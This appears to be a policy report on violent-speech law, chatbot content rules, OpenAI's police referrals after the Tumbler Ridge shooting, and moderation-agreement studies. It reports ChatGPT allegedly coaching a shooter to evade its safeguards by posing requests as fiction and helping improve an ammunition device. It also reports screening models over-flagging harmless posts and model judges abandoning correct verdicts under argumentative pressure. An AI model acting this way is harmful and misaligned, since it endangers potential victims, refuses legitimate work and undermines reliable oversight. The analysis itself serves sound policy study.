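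The replies are weak against refusals to write threats or calls to attack real people, because those refusals deprive almost nobody of anything valuable, but they are much stronger against limits on historical facts. OpenAI could better defend its October rule by publishing how many answers the rule restricts and what share of them involve a user with warning signs. It could include these figures in the Community Safety Report it has promised for early 2027.

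### Five requests under four standards

No court or company has ruled on the five requests below, so the results are this report's own application of the tests. They are for comparison only, and a close case could be decided differently. The table assumes that an ordinary adult makes each request, then sends the threat, publishes the other three texts, and keeps the answer to the question private. It also assumes that the novel's town is invented, the essay names no living person, and the building is a letting agency. The "typical company rule" bans threats, incitement, promotion and facilitation, and takes context into account.

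| Request | US law | European law | Rabat test | Typical company rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A demagogue's speech for a novel | Protected: it directs no real person to act | Very probably protected: the story and the invented target make the context harmless | Not met: no intent to incite and no real group at risk | Write it |
| An essay defending political violence | Protected as advocacy | Usually protected, but riskier during a wave of attacks or if it creates a danger of terrorism | Not met unless it also incites hatred of a national, racial or religious group | Unclear: it depends on what *promote* means |
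| A death threat to a former partner | Punishable as a true threat if the sender was at least reckless | Punishable under national law | Not relevant: the threat is personal, but Article 19 lets states ban it | Refuse |
| A post sending a crowd to burn a named building tonight | Incitement if the user intends the arson and people are likely to come | Punishable, usually without proof that anyone was likely to come | Not met: a letting agency is not a protected group | Refuse |
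| A building's busiest hours, after questions about past shootings | No incitement or threat; a person who answered could be an accomplice only with intent to help | No public statement; a person who helped would need a guilty mind | Not relevant: nobody is advocating anything | Withhold the hours if the conversation suggests a plan |

The standards disagree least about the novel and the death threat. A developer would get the same result for the novel under any of them. Either the American or the European standard would work for the death threat, but a company that adopted only the Rabat test would have no rule against it.

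Two of the legal standards could fail to catch the arson post, although it looks like just as easy a case. If the user has six followers who live abroad, the post may not meet the likelihood requirement in *Brandenburg*, though a prosecutor might try a charge of solicitation. The Rabat test would be relevant if the building were a mosque, but a post from an unknown user with a small audience might still fall short on the speaker and extent factors. A model can refuse to write the post regardless of audience size. This is the clearest case for a company rule that keeps the direction requirement and drops the others, because a user with an honest purpose has almost no use for a ready-to-publish order to burn down a real building tonight.

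An undergraduate's essay on why the German officers were right to try to kill Hitler is the hardest case to settle from the companies' published rules. If *promote* in Anthropic's policy means presenting violence favourably, the student can't get help with the essay. If it means urging people to commit violence, the essay is fine. The second reading is better because it allows a large part of political philosophy, and Anthropic could adopt it by adding a sentence to the policy.

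Whether ChatGPT answers the question about busy hours depends on warning signs that OpenAI has not defined, because neither the speech tests nor the October limits settle it. The October limits would shorten ChatGPT's answers to the earlier questions about past shootings, but they can't apply to the question about the building, because no company would refuse to tell students when the canteen is quiet. If the conversation suggests that the user is planning an attack, the model can withhold the hours and ask why the user needs them, which would be a very small burden on a student who only wants to avoid the lunch queue.

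## When a conversation is reported to the police

A model can refuse to answer a user who seems to be planning an attack, but the user may attack anyway, so someone at the company has to decide whether to tell the police. OpenAI describes that decision in language similar to that of incitement and threat law, although its staff are answering a different question from a court's.

### From flag to referral

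OpenAI's automated systems, including classifiers (programs that sort text into categories) and lists of blocked terms, flag conversations for trained reviewers. A reviewer considers the conversation and the user's behaviour over time, and can dismiss the flag, close the account or escalate the case. Staff investigate a small share of cases in more depth, assessing the risk against structured criteria and consulting mental health and behavioural experts about difficult cases. If they find an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others", OpenAI notifies the police.

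This kind of review is fairly new. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* says the company's investigators once looked for fraud, foreign influence operations and child abuse material, but not for signs of psychological distress. Slashdot's *OpenAI Is Scanning Users' ChatGPT Conversations and Reporting Content To Police* says that by August 2025 OpenAI was sending conversations about harming others to a small team, which could report an "imminent threat of serious physical harm". The later wording replaces *threat*, which is something a user makes, with *risk*, which the company estimates itself.

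Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a "tiny group" that has millions of messages to go through and "cannot keep up". OpenAI's own description doesn't give the size of the team or how long a flagged conversation waits for a reader. A slow queue is a serious problem for a test based on imminence, because an attack may happen before anyone reads the conversation.

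### Predicting an act

The word *imminent* comes from *Brandenburg*, and police and judges often call a threat *credible* when they think someone should take it seriously. Courts apply both words to something a person has already said. A judge asks whether a speech was about to provoke its listeners to violence, or whether the target of a threat had reason to fear it, while a reviewer at OpenAI has to guess what one user will do next.

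A reviewer deciding whether to call the police has to predict violence, so whether the user has a weapon may matter more than anything they typed. A furious poem about killing a landlord is more violent than a photograph of a shotgun followed by a question about when the rent office closes, but the photograph and the question are a better reason to make a report. A court can convict a person of making threats without deciding whether the violence would ever have happened, but that is mostly what a reviewer needs to know.

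### Tumbler Ridge

On February 10, 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and younger brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school and shot herself, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026) reports that 27 people were injured. Within two weeks of the attack, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025 without telling the police.

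O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained the company's decision in a February 26 letter to Canada's AI minister. She wrote that an automated system had detected the account and that human reviewers had considered both a ban and a referral. They closed the account but "did not identify credible and imminent planning". OpenAI had since made its referral criteria more flexible, so that a user no longer had to discuss a target, means and timing. O'Leary wrote that the company would have referred the account under the new criteria. She also disclosed that Van Rootselaar had opened a second account, which OpenAI found only after her name became public.

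The reviewers may have been right that no attack was imminent in June 2025. The attack came almost eight months later, and one American appeals court considered three weeks too long to count as imminent under *Brandenburg*. If the same account would now qualify for a referral, *imminent* can no longer mean that violence is expected soon.

Canadian law already uses *imminent* in this looser sense. In *Smith v. Jones* (1999), the Supreme Court of Canada considered when public safety justifies disclosing what an accused man had told a psychiatrist hired by his lawyer. It asked for a clear risk of death or serious injury to an identifiable person or group, and for imminent danger. But the majority thought a vow to kill someone three years later, on leaving prison, could count as imminent if it was detailed and intense enough to convince a reasonable bystander that the killing would happen. In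 that ruling, *imminent* means something close to *urgent*. If OpenAI uses the word the same way, it should say so.

O'Leary wrote in the letter that OpenAI had brought in experts to refine its criteria "several months ago", so at least some of that work came before the shooting. She did not mention anyone applying the new criteria to accounts already banned for violence. There must be far fewer of those accounts than there are conversations on ChatGPT, and reviewers have already read them once. Whenever a company lowers its threshold for reporting to the police, it should review the accounts it has already banned for violence.

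The ban achieved little. Van Rootselaar learned that OpenAI had noticed her, and she carried on with another account. The Canadian Press summarizes two *Mother Jones* articles based on her conversations. According to one, ChatGPT advised her to get round its safeguards by describing mass shootings as fictional or hypothetical. According to the other, it called an ammunition device she had 3D-printed "super cute" and later advised her on how to improve it. If the reports are accurate, ChatGPT taught her to disguise her requests as fiction, which reviewers find especially hard to judge.

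### The lawsuits and the duty to warn

Seven families sued OpenAI in a California federal court on April 29, alleging that ChatGPT's design was dangerous and that the company had decided not to warn the police (Field, *OpenAI Sued Over ChatGPT Role In Canada School Shooting*, 2026). School staff, students and others filed 30 more suits in September (Chiang, *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting*, 2026). British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed OpenAI for the new suits, saying it had walked away from mediation (The Canadian Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026). The province then sued too, for negligence and unsafe design (TechSpot, *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026).

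The plaintiffs' most damaging allegation is that in June 2025 two OpenAI reviewers considered Van Rootselaar a credible threat to other people's physical safety and advised the company to alert the Canadian authorities (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*). British Columbia alleges that the company's leaders rejected the advice (Law360, *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*). This could be compatible with OpenAI's account, since the leaders may have agreed that the threat was credible but not that it was imminent. The reviewers' alleged warning gives these plaintiffs much stronger evidence that OpenAI knew of the threat than the victims of the Florida State University shooting have, because those victims' lawyers say nobody at OpenAI reviewed the gunman's conversations.

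Knowing about a danger doesn't usually create a duty to report it. In most of the United States, a bartender who overhears a customer planning a murder can legally keep quiet. Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, argues that OpenAI falls under an exception that California created for psychotherapists.

The exception comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at Berkeley, told a university psychologist that he was going to kill a woman. The psychologist could easily have identified her as Tatiana Tarasoff. He asked the campus police to detain Poddar, and they did, but they released him because he seemed rational. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and two months later Poddar killed her. Justice Mathew Tobriner of the California Supreme Court wrote that "the protective privilege ends where the public peril begins." The court held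 that when a therapist determines, or by professional standards should determine, that a patient presents a serious danger of violence, the therapist must use reasonable care to protect the intended victim.

Stacey says that ChatGPT acted rather like a therapist for some users, including Van Rootselaar. OpenAI correctly replies that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist, but the court in *Tarasoff* relied more on the relationship between therapist and patient than on the licence. Another weakness in the comparison is that a therapist has met the patient and agreed to treat them, whereas OpenAI's reviewers saw Van Rootselaar's words only after software had flagged them.

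Stacey may also need to show that there was an identifiable victim. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), a county had released a boy who had said he would kill a young child in the neighbourhood. The California Supreme Court found that the county had no duty to warn the neighbourhood, because the boy had not said which child. The outcome could therefore depend on whether Van Rootselaar mentioned her school or anyone in it before June 2025.

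*OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026) reports that OpenAI first asked the court to dismiss the cases in September, arguing that they belonged in British Columbia. The plaintiffs answered that nearly everyone who had reviewed the account worked in California, and that British Columbia's rules on wrongful death would leave some families with very little. In November, when it faced 41 suits, OpenAI argued that it had no duty to warn. It also claims that the First Amendment protects conversations with chatbots, as it does books and video games. This defence is stronger against claims about what ChatGPT wrote than against a claim that OpenAI should have called the police.

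No judge appears to have ruled on the duty to warn by early December 2026. On December 3 Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ruled only on whether the chat logs should stay secret. To keep them secret, OpenAI had cited British Columbia's privacy law, the continuing police investigation and the Stored Communications Act, a US law that restricts disclosure of users' communications. Corley rejected all three arguments, noting that the police had not asked for secrecy and the province opposed it, and finding that OpenAI had not shown that the Act applied to ChatGPT. She ordered the release of the logs on December 8, except for conversations about weapons and explosives and some narrow redactions.

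### More referrals

OpenAI made 200 or more referrals in the third quarter of 2026, after loosening its criteria. Rijo notes that the company did not say which countries received them or how many led to arrests. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists the number of government requests it received in the first half of the year, including 28 emergency requests. The page also lists 126,597 reports about child exploitation but gives no figure for OpenAI's reports about violence.

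In one case, a 25-year-old former Goldman Sachs analyst in Florida told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month, according to IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), which draws on *USA Today*. OpenAI reported him to the FBI, which passed two months of his messages to the county sheriff in May. When officers visited the woman, she showed them screenshots of harassing and threatening messages he had sent her. He pleaded guilty to three felonies, including aggravated stalking and making written threats to kill, and received eight years' probation. According to 박's *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* (2026), he had told ChatGPT about buying several guns, but his lawyer said he owned none.

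In Brazil, police arrested a 36-year-old farmer after OpenAI reported two months of conversations about killing his eight-year-old son and attacking police officers. Rijo writes that the farmer spent 54 days in custody before he was released with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from the boy. The farmer's lawyer denies that he is guilty.

In both cases, investigators reportedly received what the user had typed without ChatGPT's replies. This is a serious omission because if ChatGPT had proposed a story and asked what the villain would do next, the user's answer alone could read like a confession. The replies might also show ChatGPT encouraging the plan, and OpenAI would have less reason to volunteer that. In Florida, the woman's screenshots gave the police independent evidence. A company that refers a user should send both sides of the relevant conversation.

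Anthropic also reports users. *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a Florida woman who faces a second-degree felony charge after telling Claude about violent ideas. If the charge rests only on what she typed, a court may have to decide whether someone can threaten a person by writing to a chatbot. In *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, the consultant Brinsa (2026) counts two such referrals in six weeks, the other over an alleged threat to Anthropic's chief executive. Brinsa says the company has published no threshold for either.

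### Counting the people who would never attack

A looser threshold for reporting finds more attackers, but attackers are so rare that almost all the additional referrals will concern people who are not attackers. In a hypothetical case, a chatbot has a billion users, and each year 100 of them carry out a serious attack after giving some sign of it in their conversations.

| Threshold | Attackers referred | Attackers missed | Other users referred | Other users per attacker |
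|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 20 | 80 | 800 | 40 |
| Looser | 60 | 40 | 60,000 | 1,000 |

The looser threshold correctly excludes 99.994 percent of the people who would never attack anyone, but it still refers 1,000 of them for each attacker. Compared with the strict threshold, it refers 40 more attackers and 59,200 more people who would have hurt nobody, or 1,480 for each additional attacker. Police can't prevent every attack they hear about. If a visit stops one attacker in four, the extra referrals prevent 10 attacks, with 5,920 mistaken referrals for each attack prevented.

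The company could probably afford the work. Suppose reviewers spend 15 minutes on each case and refer one in 20 to the police. The strict threshold would need two or three full-time reviewers and the looser one about 167, which is not many for a company with a billion users. Police forces would have a harder time, because they would have to respond in person to about 165 referrals a day.

Whether 5,920 mistaken referrals are worth one prevented attack depends on what happens to the people referred. Most of us would accept that many short, polite visits to stop a school shooting. Armed raids on all 5,920, or 54 days in custody for even a small fraction of them, would be much harder to justify. A company chooses the threshold for referral, but it has little say over what the police do next.

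### Privacy and earlier reporting

Many users are uneasy about who reads their conversations. Cox (2026) reported in *Inside ‘Project Lily’* that people read ChatGPT users' prompts, some of them sensitive and personal, to help improve the models. Two users have filed a proposed class action over outside reviewers, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. Referrals make this more serious because a company may choose to give police a suspect's private messages, which they would otherwise need a warrant to read. The Stored Communications Act allows such disclosures in an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury. If the Act doesn't cover chatbots, the emergency requirement would not bind OpenAI.

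Fear of a referral could also make some people more dangerous. Justice William Clark, dissenting in *Tarasoff*, argued that patients who could not rely on confidentiality would avoid treatment or hold back what they most needed to discuss. A man who is frightened by his own thoughts about his former wife, and has told only a chatbot, might likewise stop talking about them. Writers could be reported by mistake, because a private draft of a murderer's monologue looks much like a murderer's diary. A user who fantasizes about killing the president may be punished far more harshly in a dictatorship than in Canada, so a global company also has to consider which police force will receive its report.

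Supporters of earlier reporting can point to the eight deaths in Tumbler Ridge and to employees who allegedly wanted to call the police. They can also argue that the police are in a better position to judge. An officer may be able to check whether someone owns guns or whether a former partner has complained, and can visit the person to talk. A reviewer in San Francisco can do none of this. If the police can quickly rule out most harmless people, a company can reasonably send them weaker cases. But relying on the police has limits. In *Tarasoff*, the campus police met Poddar, found him rational and let him go.

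The best compromise is probably to let imminence decide how quickly a company calls the police, not whether it does. Before calling, the company could require some sign that the violence has moved beyond the user's imagination, such as a weapon, knowledge of a real person's daily movements, or messages already sent to a victim. This test would allow a referral months before an attack while protecting most novelists and most people who are only venting. It appears stricter than OpenAI's current criteria, and it would miss attackers who reveal none of these signs. Nobody can say whether it would have caught Van Rootselaar until the contents of her first account are public.

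Someone outside the companies would also need to check their decisions. British Columbia's privacy commissioner has ordered OpenAI to produce documents about the shooting, and OpenAI is challenging the order in court, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). That challenge is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's attempt to use the province's privacy law to keep the chat logs sealed.

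### Ending chats and pausing accounts

OpenAI announced some milder measures on October 30, along with its limits on answers about past attacks. According to Constantin, ChatGPT will be able to end a conversation by itself if the user seems fixated on violence or on badly hurting somebody. Bot Mutiny adds that OpenAI may temporarily pause a user's account after repeatedly ending their chats for this reason. Since July, OpenAI has alerted parents with linked accounts if it deactivates their teenager's account over violence. It is working on a similar alert for pauses.

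A mistaken pause does far less damage than a mistaken police referral, so OpenAI can reasonably pause a chat on weaker evidence. However, ending a chat leaves a lonely person without whatever restraint the model was providing, and someone planning an attack learns to be more careful or to use another service. Unlike the other measures, an alert can bring in somebody who knows the user. Van Rootselaar had described herself to ChatGPT as a minor with mental health problems, but an alert would have reached her mother only if the two had linked their accounts.

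For these reasons, the model should try to calm the user and suggest a real person to talk to before it ends the chat. It would be useful if OpenAI's first Community Safety Report, due in early 2027, disclosed how many people opened another account after a pause and how many of them OpenAI later referred to the police.

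## Whether people and machines can apply these tests consistently

Two OpenAI reviewers allegedly wanted to alert the police about Jesse Van Rootselaar, and the company's leaders allegedly overruled them. A legal test is of little use in a content policy if people applying it to the same conversation reach different answers. Researchers have measured how well people and models agree about hate speech, harassment and violent posts, which overlap with incitement and true threats but don't match them exactly.

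### Turning a legal test into labels

Researchers first break a test into questions that someone can answer about a single text. For the post about the landlord's house, they might ask whether it tells people to commit a crime, whether it names a target and whether it gives a time. Several people answer separately, each answer becomes a label, and a rule combines the labels into a verdict. The researchers settle any disagreements, treat the result as correct, and score a program against it.

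Raw agreement percentages can mislead because most posts are harmless. Two reviewers who each flag 5 posts in 100 at random will still agree on about 90 of the 100. A statistic called kappa corrects for this: 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. In *Unifying Models of Intergroup Hostility in Online Discourse* (2026), two annotators labelling "action orientation" agreed on 93 percent of posts, but their kappa was only 0.50, which means chance alone would have produced agreement on about 86 percent.

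Researchers usually rate programs by their F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the program's flags that were correct) with recall (the share of the texts it should have flagged that it did flag). A score of 1 means both are perfect.

Zufall and colleagues made an early attempt to do this with the EU's rules on incitement to hatred and violence. They first showed German prosecutors 156 posts, which were invented because the prosecutors would have had to investigate real ones. The prosecutors agreed well with each other. Laypeople who had only the text of the German statute agreed very little, but others who answered a series of smaller questions agreed more, and their answers were closer to the prosecutors'.

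The team then had two laypeople label 1,000 German posts, most of them real. A lawyer labelled 101 of these, and the team trained a program on the full set.

| Question | Agreement between pairs of people (kappa) | Program's score (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Does the post mention a group of people? | 0.49 to 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Does the group share a nationality, race, religion or similar trait? | 0.42 to 0.67 | 0.75 |
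| Does the post incite violence? | 0.56 to 0.74 | 0.72 |
| Does it incite hatred? | 0.00 to 0.39 | 0.11 |
| Is it punishable? | 0.33 to 0.43 | 0.39 |

The program did slightly better on the last question (0.42) when it answered the smaller questions first and combined the results. This method also lets a reviewer see which answer led to the verdict.

Zufall and colleagues conclude that people agree on the facts but disagree on the interpretation. This isn't quite convincing, because people's verdict on a post follows automatically from their earlier answers, so any disagreement about interpretation must already be in those answers. The low kappa is probably due in part to how few posts counted as punishable, only 40 of the 1,000.

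They also needed a rule for irony and sarcasm, and chose to treat doubtful posts as not punishable, as a criminal court would. A company could reasonably do the opposite when deciding whether to refuse a request, but keep the court's rule when deciding whether to ban a user.

### How far people agree

People agree more about whether something is present than about how bad it is. For *The Punjabi Geet Toxicity Dataset (PGT-FG)* (2026), four annotators labelled 158 segments of Punjabi songs. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.84 for profanity, 0.64 for violence and 0.57 for severity. A company should therefore expect less consistent decisions from a policy that depends on how violent a lyric is than from one that depends only on whether it contains violence.

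*BingoGuard* (Yin, Laban and colleagues, 2025) found similar disagreement about answers from AI models. It used a scale with one safe level and four harmful ones, running roughly from general discussion of a harmful subject to usable instructions, sometimes with encouragement. At least three annotators labelled each of 200 answers, reaching a kappa of 0.53. A second statistic, which gives small disagreements less weight than large ones, was 0.67, so many of the disagreements were presumably between neighbouring levels.

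Training and discussion help people label content more consistently. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) report that two of them labelled 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky. The pair first labelled 100 posts, discussed their disagreements and wrote rules for difficult cases. They reached a kappa of 0.81 on the full set, which also contained many easier decisions about nudity and pornography. Most of their remaining disagreements concerned rudeness, intolerance and threats.

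### "Kill it with fire!"

Majumdar and colleagues tested whether models moderate better from written rules or from earlier decisions, a contrast they borrow from legal systems based on codes and on precedents. They gave a model either Bluesky's labels, the reasons for its policy and detailed rules, or short definitions and examples of past decisions. On 1,000 random posts, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash scored an F1 of 0.60 with rules and 0.59 with typical examples, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra scored 0.41 with rules and 0.42 with examples. Bluesky's own moderation system scored 0.22.

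Precedents worked badly when the researchers chose the ones most similar to the post under review, which is roughly what a lawyer would do. Across ten models, those precedents led the models to wrongly flag 28.7 percent of harmless random posts, compared with 13.6 percent with typical examples. This may be partly because the harmless examples came from organizations such as news outlets and universities, so the models saw few angry posts that moderators had allowed. American lawyers, by contrast, learn the limits of incitement and threat law largely from cases like *Hess* and *Watts*, in which the speaker won.

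Two models given the same full set of rules could still label a post differently. One post attacked a government and included the words "Kill it with fire!" Alibaba's Qwen3.5 labelled it a threat, with the explanation that the phrase "constitutes incitement to violence". Google's Gemma 4 classified it as hyperbole about an institution and marked it safe. Gemma labelled another post, "Punching nazis should be as American as baseball and apple pie", a threat, while Qwen allowed it as political opinion.

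*Brandenburg* would almost certainly protect both posts, since neither directs anyone to commit a crime soon. But the models were applying a Bluesky label that covers "threats, incitement, or advocacy of harm", three categories that American law separates. When Gemma and Qwen disagreed, two authors judged which model had made the better decision. The kappa between the two authors was 0.27, so many of these posts had no clear human answer for either model to match.

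More detailed rules can reduce this kind of disagreement. In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, Berlin and Swanda (2026) wrote long definitions of harassment, hate speech and non-violent crime, with required elements, exceptions and worked examples. The harassment definition is more than 300 lines long. Three people and three leading models used each definition to label 392 test conversations. On non-violent crime, the people were not unanimous in 30.1% of conversations, compared with 8.4% for the models. On harassment, the category closest to threats, the rates were similar, at 4.3% for the people and 3.8% for the models.

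The people seem to have had trouble keeping so many rules in mind. For example, they flagged death threats with no identifiable target, although the definition required more than alarming words. Models can reread 300 lines without fatigue, but their agreement doesn't prove they are accurate, because they can share a mistake. Cost is another difficulty. GPT-5.4 Nano, a small model of the kind a company might use to screen every conversation cheaply, disagreed with the other models about ten times as often as larger models in its family did.

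### Readiness, calls, approval and glorification

A German competition, GermEval 2026, came closer to testing the distinctions in criminal law. It used tweets from a right-wing extremist network and asked programs to separate several kinds of violent statement, some of which resemble German offences. After the firebombing of a letting agency, they might look like this:

- *Readiness for violence*: "I'll burn down the next one myself."
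- *Call to violence*: "Somebody burn down the next one."
- *Approval*: "It was right to burn it down."
- *Glorification*: "The men who lit that fire are heroes."

Programs could also choose "nothing", or "other" for worrying violent statements that fitted none of these. *Nürnberg NLP @ GermEval Shared Task 2026* (Steigerwald, Rudolph and Albrecht, 2026) describes the winning system, which took a majority vote among nine trained models. It scored 54.84 out of 100 on this task, measured by macro-F1, an average that gives each of the six classes equal weight. If the system scored about 98 on the harmless class, which made up almost 97 percent of the training tweets, it averaged only about 46 on the other five.

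The same team scored 89.56 on the separate task of detecting whether a tweet called on readers to do something specific, including lawful acts such as joining a demonstration or a boycott. This second task had the advantage of only two possible answers and 1,434 positive training examples, compared with 197 for calls to violence and 27 for glorification in the first. Still, the gap suggests that a model can recognize an instruction to readers much more reliably than it can sort violent statements by their function.

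The organizers withheld the correct labels for the test tweets, so the results don't show which of the four kinds the system confused most. Approval and glorification look hardest to tell apart, because the definitions separate them by degree, with glorification presenting violence as heroic. Readiness and calls to violence should be easier, since a reader can ask who is supposed to commit the act.

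The team's own estimates of its performance were also misleading. Between its first and last submissions, its internal score for the violence task rose from 51.56 to 66.25, while its score on the hidden test fell from 53.43 to 51.10. A company that tests a classifier only on its own collection of violent messages could likewise think the classifier was improving when it was getting worse on other messages.

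### Verdicts under pressure

Users often argue when a model refuses a request. *Jagged Judges* (2026), a study from Meta, tested whether models change their verdicts when challenged. Nine models judged texts for safety, toxicity and other qualities. Trivial changes, such as adding random characters to the instructions, altered only 2 to 9 percent of verdicts on average. Scripted objections repeated over several turns changed 25 to 71 percent, depending on the model. When another AI model adapted its arguments to the conversation, 62 to 91 percent changed.

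On the first turn, the most effective tactic was a false claim that three independent reviewers disagreed. Most changed verdicts moved away from the correct answer, 56 to 63 percent under scripted pressure and 70 percent under adaptive pressure. If a judge is initially right in about 60 percent of difficult cases and then changes yes-or-no answers at random, about 60 percent of the changes will be for the worse, so the scripted objections may have been uninformative rather than misleading.

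The researchers deliberately chose borderline texts. On one set of ordinary examples, the share of verdicts changed by scripted pressure was 5 to 13 percentage points lower, but adaptive pressure was about as effective as it was on the borderline texts. The researchers didn't run the same test on people, so human reviewers might also change their verdicts under pressure.

A company can keep a user's later arguments from changing a verdict by having a separate model judge the request without seeing them. But some of those arguments supply context that the first verdict lacked, as when a hospital receptionist explains that a threatening message is a voicemail to transcribe. As an inexpensive compromise, a company could ask several models at the start and send the texts they disagree on to a person. In the study, verdicts were least stable on texts that had already divided the nine models.

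### Refusing the harmless and missing the dangerous

Many chatbots rely on separate programs to screen prompts and answers, and these programs both flag safe content and miss unsafe content. Majumdar and colleagues tested Llama Guard 4, Meta's screening model, on 1,000 posts from verified organizations that their annotators unanimously considered safe. Under its own rules, it flagged 15 percent of them. It also missed 47 percent of the unsafe posts in a set that Bluesky had already moderated. When given Bluesky's rules, which differ from Meta's, it still flagged about 4 percent of the safe posts and missed about 39 percent of the unsafe ones. Llama 4, the general model on which Llama Guard 4 is based, flagged 2 percent of the safe posts and missed 4 percent of the unsafe ones.

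Automated systems make several familiar errors with harmless violent language. Berlin and Swanda found that short definitions led models to flag both fiction with no real target and hostility aimed at the AI. Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026), in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, found that programs mistook tweets quoting hatred for tweets expressing it. The same mistake would affect a history student translating a pamphlet. Yin and colleagues say that training their program on harmless sentences, such as one about a programmer who "killed the hanging process", reduces false alarms. Gemini also refused up to 0.7 percent of Majumdar and colleagues' moderation requests, which asked it to classify posts under written rules.

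Programs miss harmful text that isn't blatant. On Yin and colleagues' scale, GPT-4o, now long out of date, detected 93 percent of the most severe answers but only 21 percent of the mildest harmful ones. Not every miss is a failure, because some companies would allow many of the mildest answers.

Evidence about chatbots that help people who present themselves as criminals is harder to interpret. *Large Language Models' Complicit Responses to Illicit Instructions across Socio-Legal Contexts* (2025) tests models with illicit requests based on offences in Chinese and American law, and legal experts sorted the offences into violent and non-violent ones. Such a study can show which crimes a model will discuss or assist, but its prompts don't come from people planning those crimes. The logs in the Florida State University and Tumbler Ridge cases are from attackers, but they reached the courts because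 people died, so they can't show how often a chatbot helps a would-be attacker or talks one out of it.

The moderation studies also do not measure how often a chatbot refuses requests for a thriller or a historical pamphlet. A developer could measure this by submitting matched requests, such as one for a militia leader's speech set in an invented town and one for the same speech set in a real town, and could publish how often its model refuses each.

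All these errors are harder to manage when the content being sought is rare. Tonneau and colleagues had three people label each of 540,000 tweets from one day in 2022. Only 0.29 percent were hateful, and about a tenth of those were violent. GPT-5.1 found most of the hateful tweets only by wrongly flagging a great many others. Programs were more useful for ranking tweets, since about half of the hateful ones fell in the top 3.2 percent by score. Even in that group, only about one tweet in 22 was hateful. OpenAI's system of automated flags and human review faces the same problem, and planned attacks are far rarer than hateful tweets.

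### What a text can show

The target and the call to act are usually visible in the text, and the scores mostly support this. Programs did fairly well at finding groups, incitement to violence and calls to action, although people agreed only modestly on "action orientation", which is a reason for caution. An address or a deadline should be at least as easy to find, but none of these studies scored those separately.

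Intent and likelihood depend mostly on facts outside the text. Zufall and colleagues came closest to testing the two together when they asked whether posts incited hatred. Under the German definition they used, a post must be capable of creating or intensifying a hostile attitude, and its author must intend that. People agreed least on this question, and the program's score on it was nearly the lowest. The result fits the theory that intent and likelihood are hard to judge from text alone, but only 14 posts were labeled as inciting hatred, too few to settle much.

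Berlin and Swanda have models label intent, which they define as an attempt to cause or obtain harm. The models' labels can agree because they are based on what the user asked for. A tenant who requests a frightening note to the landlord as a joke may get the same label as one who plans to send it. Even when kappa is high, the label is enough to justify a refusal but not a conviction or a referral.

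No study here labelled how likely a text was to lead to violence, which would require knowing which texts had done so. A program's confidence score is a poor substitute because it reflects the program's estimate of whether a text breaks the rules, not how likely the text is to lead to violence. Yin and colleagues found that Llama Guard 3's average confidence on harmful answers exceeded 90 percent at every level of severity.
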